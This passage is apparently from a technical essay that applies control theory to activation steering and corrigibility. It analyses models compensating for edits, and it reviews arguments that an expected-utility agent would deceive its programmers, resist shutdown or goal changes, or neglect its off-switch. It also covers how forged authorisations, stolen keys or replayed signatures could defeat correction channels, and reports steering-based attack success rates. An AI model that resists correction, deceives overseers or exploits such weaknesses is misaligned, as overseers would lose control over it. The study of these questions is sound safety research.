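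Gradient descent can produce this result without a special mechanism for avoiding the edit. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is the sum of 100 weights, and an edit lowers one of them by 1. All 100 affect the loss equally, so training raises them all by the same amount. Once each has risen by 0.01, the behaviour is back at full strength, but training has undone only 1% of the edit. In control terms, the loop regulates the behaviour rather than the edited weight, and spreads its correction over everything that affects the behaviour.

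A real network is less uniform, and Glass and colleagues did not trace where the compensation arose. Training can build a replacement when developers design it to. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly found a direction that controlled refusal, ablated it together with all earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The resulting models had several directions that could each produce refusal on their own. Ordinary fine-tuning might do something similar by accident, though in Glass and colleagues' models, existing parts of the network could have compensated instead.

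Fine-tuning can also weaken edits that change facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in language models and then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 edits in Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. Training only the layers without edits erased more of the edits than training all layers, so an edit can lose its effect even when the weights that contain it stay fixed. But nothing in the training data favored the old facts, so this decay may just be interference, whereas the return of refusal looks more like error correction.

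Inspecting the weights is therefore not enough to show that an edit still works. Suppose a company edits a model's weights to make it more honest, and a customer then fine-tunes the model on sales conversations in which exaggeration leads to sales. The company could compare the weights, find the edit 99% intact and conclude that the model is still more honest, even though its answers have returned to what they were before the edit. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

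They also expect that steering along the old direction might no longer work on a model that has recovered this way, because the behaviour may now depend on other directions. They did not test this, but a simple experiment could reapply the original edit after training, compute a new direction from the trained model, and compare how much each changes the behaviour. If only the new direction worked, developers would have to recompute their steering vectors and repeat their tests after each round of training.

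## Systems that defend their targets, and systems that accept correction

A simple feedback loop cancels pushes on the quantity it regulates, y, but does not resist a change to its reference, r. Nothing in the rule u(t+1) = u(t) + k(r − y(t)) corrects r, so if an operator changes r, the loop moves y towards the new value. The old value returns only if another loop measures the effects of the change and moves r back.

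### Two loops, one above the other

Suppose a higher loop sets the lower loop's reference. Let s be the higher loop's output and δ a shift that an operator adds to it. The lower reference is then

r = s + δ

The lower loop regulates y towards r as before. The higher loop has its own reference, R, and adjusts s by integral action:

s(t+1) = s(t) + c(R − y(t))

If both loops come to rest, the higher one requires y = R and the lower one requires y = s + δ. Therefore s = R − δ, so the higher loop has changed its output by exactly −δ.

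In this example, R = 0, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and the operator adds δ = 1 at step 0 and leaves it in place.

| Step | Higher loop's output s | Lower reference s + δ | Quantity y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.21 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 10 | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 20 | −0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 30 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The redefinition has only a temporary effect. By step 4, y has reached 0.86, and the lower loop would oppose a small push away from its new reference, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the target had moved. By step 30 the change has almost disappeared, although the operator's shift is still in place. If the operator then removes the shift, the lower reference drops to about −1, and y falls to about −0.86 before it recovers.

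The shift survives if the higher loop measures something that y does not affect, because then s does not change. It survives in part if the higher loop is weak. If s can move by at most 0.6, y settles at 0.4, and a proportional higher loop with gain K leaves a shift of δ/(1 + K). An operator can also make two changes that offset each other. If the higher loop regulates the sum of two lower quantities that respond equally fast, raising one reference by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so both changes last. A complete redefinition therefore lasts only if no higher loop measures its consequences.

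The idea of stacked loops comes from Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory. His *Living Control Systems* (1989) reprints a 1973 article that explains it with a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift the soldier's arm by about 30 degrees, but the arm moves only one degree, which suggests that the soldier is regulating its position. Then someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it moves with the helicopter. Powers infers a second, slower loop that regulates the angle between the arm and the line of sight by changing the reference for the arm's position. If an experimenter could secretly shift that reference by 10 degrees, the soldier would start to point past the helicopter, and the second loop would shift the reference back.

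Powers suggests that a still higher loop, which regulates obedience to orders, might explain why the soldier points at the helicopter. He thought that organisms inherit their highest references as basic conditions for survival and set their own goals at every level below. In any finite hierarchy, the top reference has no loop above it, so a change made there would last.

The higher levels are hard to test. A review of Powers's book on the blog Slate Star Codex finds the theory convincing for muscles and for keeping a safe distance from the car in front, where a driver's concern about accidents could set a longer distance on icy roads. The review is sceptical about loops that regulate goals such as communism. If Lenin lost his pen and paper and did not find another way to promote communism, a defender of the theory could say he had been regulating his social status all along. A researcher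 who claims that a language model regulates honesty should therefore decide in advance which results would count against the claim.

Nobody seems to have identified two such loops within a language model. To see how they might work, suppose a vector makes a model aim for short answers when the user has asked for a detailed explanation. If the model compared its text with the request, it might return to longer answers even though the vector had changed its target length. Further training is a better-documented example of a process that measures an edit's consequences from outside. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal that an edit to the weights had removed.

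### Why an agent might protect its goal

A feedback loop reverses a change only after the change has affected something the loop measures. An agent that can predict the effects of a change to its goal could act before the change is made. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why an agent could do this just by pursuing its goal, without any drive for self-preservation. They consider an agent that chooses the action it expects to score highest on a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent also uses U to evaluate having a different utility function.

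For example, suppose an agent that values only paperclips expects to make 100 of them if it keeps this goal and 5 if its programmers make it value staples instead. The change would mean 95 fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. Knowing that the programmers always meant it to make staples wouldn't remove this reason, because U doesn't depend on what they meant. That knowledge may even give the agent a reason to deceive them about its goal.

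Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite such incentives. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

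These arguments concern agents that maximise expected utility. Developers do not build language models that way, so the arguments apply to a model only as far as its behaviour resembles such an agent's. To resist a steering vector on these grounds, a model would also have to recognise that the vector changes its goals and have some means of stopping it.

Soares and colleagues study a simplified case in which programmers can press a button to shut an agent down. The agent has one utility function for normal operation and receives a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the shutdown reward is 4, and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. The agent expects

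0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

If it deceives the programmers, the probability falls to 10%, but the effort reduces the value of normal operation to 9. It then expects

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

So the agent prefers to deceive the programmers. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 creates the opposite problem, an incentive to be shut down. The agent expects 15 if it does nothing, but 18.9 if it gives up 1 to raise the probability of a button press to 90%. It might then behave badly on purpose to get the programmers to press the button.

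Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception does not solve the problem, because the agent would still gain by looking for forms of manipulation that the penalty's definition missed. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to resist than one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the shutdown argument to agents with only partial information about their surroundings.

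### Utility indifference

One proposal, which goes back to Stuart Armstrong, is to pay the agent exactly enough for shutting down that it has no preference about the button. When someone presses it, the agent receives its usual utility for shutting down plus a compensation:

compensation = expected utility if nobody presses − expected utility of shutting down

In the example with a shutdown reward of 4, the compensation is 6. The agent expects a total of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so deception that reduces its reward by 1 would only lower the total to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will not give up any reward, however small, to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when someone presses the button.

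However, the agent also won't give up any utility to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and adding code that stops them when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 0.01. If it leaves this code out, the utility of shutting down falls by 100, but the compensation rises by the same amount, so the agent comes out 0.01 ahead. In feedback terms, the compensation removes the error that would make the agent resist shutdown, but also the error that would make it repair the shutdown mechanism.

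Indifference also leads to strange behaviour when outcomes depend on luck. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent receives a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility "if nobody presses" would be 10. The agent would receive the same 10 as compensation after tails, which brings its total expected utility to 10, so it builds the arm. More generally, it has an incentive to have itself shut down whenever things go badly, which removes bad luck from its calculation without preventing it.

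Soares and colleagues think that computing the expectation from what would have happened without the button press might fix the problem with the coin. They consider the neglect of the shutdown mechanism harder to fix, since it follows from the compensation itself. According to a LessWrong entry on *utility indifference*, a related version is also thought to be flawed, because its compensation subtracts the utility of shutting down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead formally define the behaviour they want, a form of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They show that an agent that meets the definition shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and does not harm its user.

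### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

An agent could also accept correction because it is unsure of its goal and expects people to know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off, which has a utility of 0.

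Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to +10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is good.

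The next table adds a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. This fixed error rate is simpler than the paper's model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

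With a perfect person, waiting is never worse, but its advantage shrinks from 4 to 0.1 as the robot grows more confident. With the fallible person in this example, who is 90% reliable, the robot defers when it is less than 90% confident, is indifferent at 90%, and bypasses the switch above that. Bypassing the switch can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would ignore its owner for the same reason.

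A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, so designers can't solve this that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. If people are not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch enabled, but uncertainty may not be enough.

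*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot and a person who have different information. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown. For example, the robot may have seen a fault that makes stopping dangerous and be unable to explain it in time. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

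### When the agent has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that deference based on uncertainty is temporary. Suppose an AI considers two goals equally likely to be the true one. If it compromises between them, it achieves 0.5 on either. If it shuts down, people will pursue the true goal and achieve 0.7. But if it avoids shutdown and watches people until it has learned which goal is true, it could achieve 0.9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

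Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about the goal. If there are other sources, the robot may disable the switch, learn about the goal from those sources, and decide for itself.

Arbital argues that an AI would have no reason to defer to people if it believed that it could not learn the true goal by watching them. The AI defers only because it believes that people act on the true goal, and in that case their behaviour is informative. Once it could learn nothing more, it would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed goal.

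The loss of deference does no harm if the AI ends up with the right goal. Arbital accepts that developers who could guarantee this would have already solved most of the problem. The worry is that developers will incorrectly specify the range of possible goals or the way the AI learns from evidence. The AI would then become confident in a wrong goal and treat people's objections as evidence it has already taken into account.

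*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, so the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the others. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty reward function gives the AI no reason to follow it.

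If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the instruction, the person's expected gain is 0.9. Carey argues that safety should depend on assumptions of this kind, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on the correctness of the whole reward function. But hard-coding fails if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the instruction. The faulty version then takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

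### Correctability as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes removing the competing goals. In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), the introduction to a series of essays, he argues that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other ultimate goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI. The AI would still do useful work, but only because those people asked for it.

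An AI whose goal is to cure cancer has a reason to avoid any change that would make it stop trying, but an AI whose goal is to let its operators change it arguably has no reason to resist them, even if the change removes that goal. In the two-loop system, the higher loop would regulate the operator's ability to shift the lower loop's reference. Shifting that reference would then cause no error in the higher loop, while anything that blocked the operator would.

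Harms also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers find and correct its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. An AI given a slightly mistaken version of a goal such as human welfare would instead protect that version.

Harms raises several serious problems with the proposal. A fully corrigible AI is highly vulnerable to misuse, because it would obey bad operators as readily as good ones. A nearly corrigible AI might become less corrigible as it learned, rather than more, and Harms does not know which would happen. Harms tried to define corrigibility mathematically and later reported that the definition had failed "catastrophically". Harms also came to doubt that nearly corrigible systems would naturally improve. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that attempting the proposal would make a superintelligent AI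 behave better on a sufficiently early try.

Essentially no empirical work had followed up on the plan when Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, so it is unknown whether training can produce a model with this goal, or whether such a model would react differently to steering. In that interview, Harms called the plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing AI development would be wiser. Even a model that wanted to accept its operators' corrections would need to know which corrections came from them.

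### Can resistance be selective?

Ideally, a model would resist an attacker's steering and accept its developer's. The toy system shows what this requires. Let p be an authorised push and q an attack:

y = u + p + q

With r = 0, the integral loop settles at u = −(p + q), which cancels both the authorised push p and the attack q. It measures only y, which depends on their sum, so it cannot keep one and remove the other. It can do this if its reference is a separate signal n that gives the size of the authorised push. With p = 1, q = 0.5 and n = 1, y settles at 1 and u at −0.5, so the loop removes the attack and keeps the authorised push.

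The loop is now only as secure as n. If n is missing, the loop cancels the developer's push as well. If an attacker can set n to 3, the loop itself moves y to 3 without any push on y, so a forged authorisation can do more damage than a forged push.

A bare activation edit contains nothing that could serve as n. If the residual stream is (2, 1) and someone adds (3, 0), later layers receive (5, 1) whether that person is a developer or an attacker. They would also receive (5, 1) if the text alone had produced it. A model could judge the edit by its content or by other information it has, but not by its origin.

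Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related distinction between a person switching the robot off and a bolt of lightning doing so. The robot can learn from the person's decision, which depends on whether the action is good, but gains nothing by allowing the lightning, which strikes regardless. Steering is more like lightning to a model that cannot connect an edit with anyone's judgement.

Developers could supply the missing information by recording an edit's provenance, meaning who made the vector, from what data and why. The software that runs the model could check this record before adding the vector. This would keep out unauthorised vectors but would not stop a mechanism inside the model from cancelling authorised ones, because the mechanism has no access to the record. The developer could tell the model about the record in its prompt. McKenzie and colleagues have shown that a prompt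 about steering can change how often a model restarts, but they used it to encourage resistance, not acceptance.

However, anyone who can write to the prompt can copy such a statement. Even a true record can be misleading, because it shows where a vector came from but not everything it does. For example, Tang and colleagues' hallucination vectors changed refusal more than hallucination.

An authenticated channel would let the operator prove that a correction is genuine. A small program outside the network could check a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and then change the model's reference or switch off its corrective mechanism. This resembles Carey's verified module. The channel's security would depend on the key and on the program that checks signatures. An attacker could steal the key, or replay an old signed instruction if the program did not check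 when and for which conversation the operator issued it.

Moving the check into the network would make forgery easier. If the model accepted edits that came with a secret pattern of activations, someone who recorded the pattern once could add it to any vector. An attacker who runs a copy of the model on their own computer controls the surrounding program and can skip the check. As in Carey's example, a capable agent with a faulty goal might also find a way to avoid the channel.

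The third option is learned discrimination, training the model to tell beneficial edits from harmful ones by their effects. Models have shown parts of this ability. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect and name injected concepts, but detection did not lead the models to resist, and it worked poorly on vectors unlike those in training. The OLMo model used a tool to remove negative steering more often than positive steering, which shows that a model can treat vectors differently, but it was not distinguishing authorised edits from attacks.

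Even an accurate classifier could do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of attacks and 5% of authorised edits, and one edit in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 edits, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 authorised edits, so about 98% of the edits the model resisted would be authorised. An attacker could also search for a vector that the classifier accepts.

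A developer may use a vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested to see how it behaves, and an attacker could use the same vector to make the model less suspicious of a trap. The two cases can't be distinguished by the vector's effect on the model.

A model judges an edit by what it has learned to treat as good, so learned discrimination is also least reliable when the model has learned the wrong thing and most needs correction. If training had taught a sales model that exaggeration helps customers, the model might classify an honesty vector as an attack. Provenance and authentication avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's judgment of the correction, but they would also authorise a harmful correction from someone with the right credentials.

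None of the steering experiments described so far tests whether any of these methods can make resistance selective. A first test could use McKenzie and colleagues' set-up with notes about the steering. The experimenter would train a model to accept steering when a valid note appears in a part of the prompt that users cannot write to, then apply the same vectors with a valid note, with no note, with a copy of the note in the user's message, and with a valid note that names a different vector. If the model resisted selectively, it would restart less often only in the first case. If the copied note worked as well, the training would have given attackers a simple way to switch the resistance off.

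## Which interventions should hold up

If a model contained an ideal integral loop, a constant steering vector would be among the first interventions to fail, and changing the loop's reference would be among the last. The evidence from current models does not match this prediction. Constant vectors have kept working through whole conversations, and nobody has shown that any edit to a model's activations changes a reference.

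### A constant vector over a whole conversation

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the most relevant test. It used Llama-3.3-70B, the model that sometimes restarted its answers in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. The system prompt told the model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and that it should deflect questions about it. A simulated user then asked about one hidden aspect of the mistake in each of five turns. With a constant honesty vector, the model stayed about as honest throughout as an unsteered model told to be honest. In a second test, the prompt asked for dismissive replies to a distressed person. A compassion vector kept the replies compassionate for ten turns, though they became less coherent.

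In both tests, the instructions called for the opposite of the behavior the vector produced. If the model had been reading its own output and correcting it toward those instructions, it should have drifted back to lying or to coldness. It did not, which is evidence against strong feedback of this kind. The tests could have missed a weak correction, because each honest answer in the context makes another one more likely.

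At the strength that worked best, the constant vector lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more, both within a turn and from one turn to the next.

### Steering at several layers

Adding vectors at several layers could reduce how much later layers undo an edit. Suppose each stretch of layers removes half of any push. A single push of 1 followed by four such stretches leaves 0.06. Four pushes of 0.25, one before each stretch, add the same total but leave 0.23. This helps only against compensation within a single forward pass. An integral loop that regulated the final value over many tokens would cancel the 0.23 as completely as the 0.06.

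In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to choose steering vectors at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B. They select pairs of latents in successive autoencoders that are active on the same inputs, point in similar directions, and occur together more often in text with the target behaviour than without it. At each layer, they average the directions of the selected latents and add the result to the residual stream. They write that this keeps the stream from recovering between edits, but their main experiments measure behaviour and fluency, not recovery. A direct test would measure how much of one edit remains just before the next.

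Nine methods were tested on eight combinations of model and behaviour. A method passed if it reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. Only CircuitSteer passed in all eight. The lower perplexity limit is very lenient, since text a hundred times more predictable than normal is probably repetitive. Other methods also did better in individual cases. On sycophancy in Llama, CircuitSteer reduced the behaviour by 0.156, a written instruction by 0.202 and Inference-Time Intervention by 0.356.

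The ablation results are also mixed. On sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method kept the text fluent. In Llama, restricting the method to one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128) and reduced toxicity equally. Steering at several layers seems more dependable across tasks, but the results do not show that this is because it defeats compensation. The method needs trained autoencoders at several layers, but takes hardly any extra compute once the vectors exist. Strong steering lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about three percentage points.

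### PID steering

Nguyen and colleagues' method, PID steering, calculates the correction at each layer from a measured error. It uses proportional, integral and derivative terms, and treats the layers as successive steps in time. They run two sets of prompts through the model, for example harmless and harmful requests, and the error at each layer is the difference between the two sets' average activations. In the sequential version, they correct the activations at one layer before computing the next layer's, so each error includes the effect of the earlier corrections.

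Near the desired activations, the average error e changes from layer k to layer k + 1 as follows:

e(k+1) = A·e(k) − A·u(k) + w(k)

Here u is the operator's correction, A describes how the layer transforms a small change on average, and w is a disturbance. In a real model A is a matrix, but a single number is enough for the argument. The disturbance arises because a layer transforms changes differently on different prompts. Suppose two prompts have errors of 1 and 3, and the layer multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. The average error is 2 and the average multiplier is 1, so the predicted average at the next layer is 2. The actual average is (0.9 + 3.3)/2 = 2.1, so w is 0.1.

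With proportional steering, u = p·e, where p is the gain. If A and w settle to constant values, the error comes to rest at

e = w/(1 − A(1 − p))

For A = 1, the remaining error is w/p, where w is the disturbance and p is the gain. A disturbance of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 1. The error stays bounded only for gains below 2, so no usable gain brings it to zero. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same for matrices, and show that the common methods of adding or ablating a difference in means are proportional controllers in this sense.

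The integral term adds up the errors from all earlier layers. Once the system settles, this sum supplies the missing 0.1 and the error is zero. The proof covers only the part of the disturbance that a correction at that layer can reach, and any other part remains. The integral term can also overshoot, so Nguyen and colleagues add a derivative term, proportional to the change in the error since the last layer, to dampen the overshoot. They demonstrated all three versions on an untrained Llama network with 150 layers. With the proportional term alone, the error levelled off above zero. With the integral term added, the error fell far below zero before settling close to zero, and the derivative term made this dip much smaller. Ordinary models have fewer layers in which the error can settle.

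The next table compares PID steering with proportional methods. In the attack tests, the aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests, so higher numbers mean more effective steering.

| Test | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations, Gemma-2-2B (4.17% without steering) | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama-3-8B (5.80% without steering) | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Attack success, Qwen2.5-14B | 90.4% | 92.7% |
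| Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Attack success, Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 79.8% |

PID steering did better every time, but usually only by a little. The toxicity figures varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so chance could explain part of those differences. The remainder in the proof seems to be small in practice.

The operator supplies the controller in these experiments. A program outside the network adds the controller's vectors, and the reference is the average activation on prompts the operator chose. The controller's success therefore does not show that the model itself regulates anything. The disturbance w is only a by-product of averaging over different prompts.

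In PID steering, Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the vectors in advance from example prompts, then add them regardless of what the model is doing. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call the method effectively open-loop. It can make up for compensation that was already present when the operator measured the errors. But if a feedback loop built up its correction over a long answer, PID steering would act on it like any other constant push.

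### Measuring the error while the model runs

Skifstad and colleagues measure the activations at every layer for every new token. At each layer they add

u = (β − v·z)Kv

where z is the current activation, v the direction of the trait, β the target along that direction and K a gain matrix. To find K they use linear-quadratic control, a standard method that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections. It takes account of how each correction will travel through the later layers, which they approximate as linear. If the target is 5, the activation measures 3 and the gain is 1, the program adds 2. If something in the model had lowered the activation to 1, the program would add 4.

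They compared the method with PID steering and with their own PID version that also measures the error live. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Model | No steering | PID, calculated in advance | PID, measured live | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

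Live measurement made almost no difference to PID steering in two of the models but a large difference in Qwen. The two PID versions define their targets differently, so the Qwen result may not be due to feedback alone. The linear-quadratic method was the most effective in all three models, but it has side effects. In Qwen-2.5-32B, it raised the score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7 but lowered MMLU from 82.8% to 75.4%. In Gemma, using it for toxicity steering raised perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26. Skifstad and colleagues calculate K only once per setting, so the extra work for each token is small.

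Projection is a simpler way to use a live measurement. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* fits a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and edits only the tokens on the wrong side of it. If ρ is a token's position along the honesty direction v (here of length one), m the boundary and s the target, the edit is

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m

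With m = 0 and s = 4, a token at −3 moves up by 7, and a token at 1 stays where it is. A gentler version reflects the token across the boundary, from −3 to 3.

Suppose that over many tokens the layers below the edit begin to counteract it, lowering the incoming value from −3 to −6. Adding a constant vector of length 7 now raises the value only to 1, while projection adds 10 and still brings it to 4. But projection doesn't control the layers above the edit, so a later layer can cancel the effect by subtracting 4. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best layers for these edits were around 26 and 29 of 80, so about 50 layers come after the edit.

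The results are among the strongest for honesty steering. In Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with projection to a target and to 80% with reflection. In a copy of Llama that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a vector computed from the original model raised the honesty score on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%. Glass and colleagues had expected that old directions might stop working on a model whose training had compensated for an edit. This result shows that a direction can still work after fine-tuning, although this fine-tuning was not compensating for an edit along that direction.

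Reflection preserved general ability best. Projection to a target reduced general ability in Llama when the target was honesty, because much ordinary text also fell near or below the boundary and so received the edit. Earlier attempts at honesty steering had done worse. For example, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that steering had only a weak effect on honesty and that fine-tuning worked better. According to the paper, most of the difference comes from its own training examples and choice of layer.

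### When two controllers compete

An operator who suspected that the last layers were compensating for the steering could measure the model's final behaviour instead, and raise the steering strength until the behaviour was right. This is also integral action, even when a developer does it by hand by raising the strength after each disappointing evaluation.

Suppose the model contains an integral loop with a target of 0, the operator runs one with a target of 1, and both have a gain of 0.5. Let a be the model's correction and b the operator's:

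y(t) = a(t) + b(t)

a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.5(0 − y(t))

b(t+1) = b(t) + 0.5(1 − y(t))

| Step | Model's correction a | Operator's correction b | Quantity y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | −2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 81 | −20 | 20.5 | 0.5 |

At y = 0.5, the model's loop measures an error of −0.5 and the operator's loop measures +0.5. The loops change their corrections by equal and opposite amounts, so y stays at 0.5 while both corrections grow without limit. If the model's gain were 0.2 and the operator's 0.6, y would settle at 0.75, but the corrections would still grow.

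The stalemate ends when one side's correction reaches its limit. If the model's correction cannot exceed 2 in size, it reaches that limit at step 9. The operator's correction then rises from 2.5 to 3, and y reaches 1. If the operator's correction cannot exceed 2 instead, the model's correction grows to −2 and y returns to 0. The side with the higher limit wins. In a language model, the operator's limit depends on how much steering it can apply before the text becomes incoherent.

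The outcome also depends on which kind of controller each side uses. The table shows where y settles if both sides correct slowly enough to be stable and neither saturates. Proportional controllers have a gain of 4.

| Model's loop | Constant push of 1 | Operator's proportional control, target 1 | Operator's integral control, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1 |
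| Integral | 0 | 0 | 0.5, with growing corrections |

The linear-quadratic method responds to the current error and stores nothing from one token to the next, so it belongs in the middle column when judged over a whole answer. It would hold up better than a constant push if the model compensated partially, but an integrator in the model would still cancel it. An operator's integral controller would completely overcome partial compensation. None of these methods stores its error over tokens, so nobody has yet seen an integral controller act against a language model's compensation.

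If one did occur, it might explain some of the incoherence under strong steering. At step 81, the operator's correction of 20.5 units and the model's opposing correction of 20 almost cancel along the regulated direction, leaving 0.5. But if the model's correction is slightly misaligned, so that 5% of it falls along an unrelated direction, it adds 1 unit there, twice the remaining intended effect. Any layers between the two corrections would also have to process a stream that contained the operator's full 20.5 units. The text could therefore become incoherent while the target behaviour hardly changed, much as larger Gemma models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer about the caracara.

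This is only a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that a long vector pushes the activations into states that never occur naturally, which can disrupt a network even if it does not oppose the vector. The loss of coherence over ten turns of compassion steering doesn't support the hypothesis, because the vector's strength was constant, and a constant push does not lead to ever-growing corrections. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could raise the strength gradually within one long answer and measure what the later layers write along the steered direction. If two controllers are competing, an opposing signal should grow before the text deteriorates, whereas if the vector is simply too long, the text should deteriorate without that signal.

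Control can also cause the failures that it then tries to correct. Ziegler (2026), in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, studied a supervising program that could block the actions of an AI agent looking for a file. Ziegler made some of the agent's actions fail whenever the supervisor became stricter. The supervisor then treated those actions as mistakes and blocked the agent from repeating them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate fell from 83% without these failures to 33% at their highest rate. A supervisor that intervened less often after causing failures brought it back to as much as 75%. Ziegler built the failures into the experiment and told the supervisor which ones it had caused, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that if steering keeps losing its effect, operators should check what it is doing to the model before steering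 harder.

### Editing what the model has stored

An operator could avoid working against the model's computation by changing a value that the computation uses. The clearest example comes from Shih and colleagues, who used a puzzle in which each move changes a state. When they edited the state in the model's activations, the model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other.

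Two checks tested whether the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer. In one, the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, and the model's answer changed accordingly. In the other, the copied activation came from a run in which the same state had led to a different result. In the first version, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the copied run's result 20% of the time. The edit also lasted in the second version when the model wrote the rest of the solution by itself, with the model continuing from the edited state in about 86% of cases at each of the next three steps.

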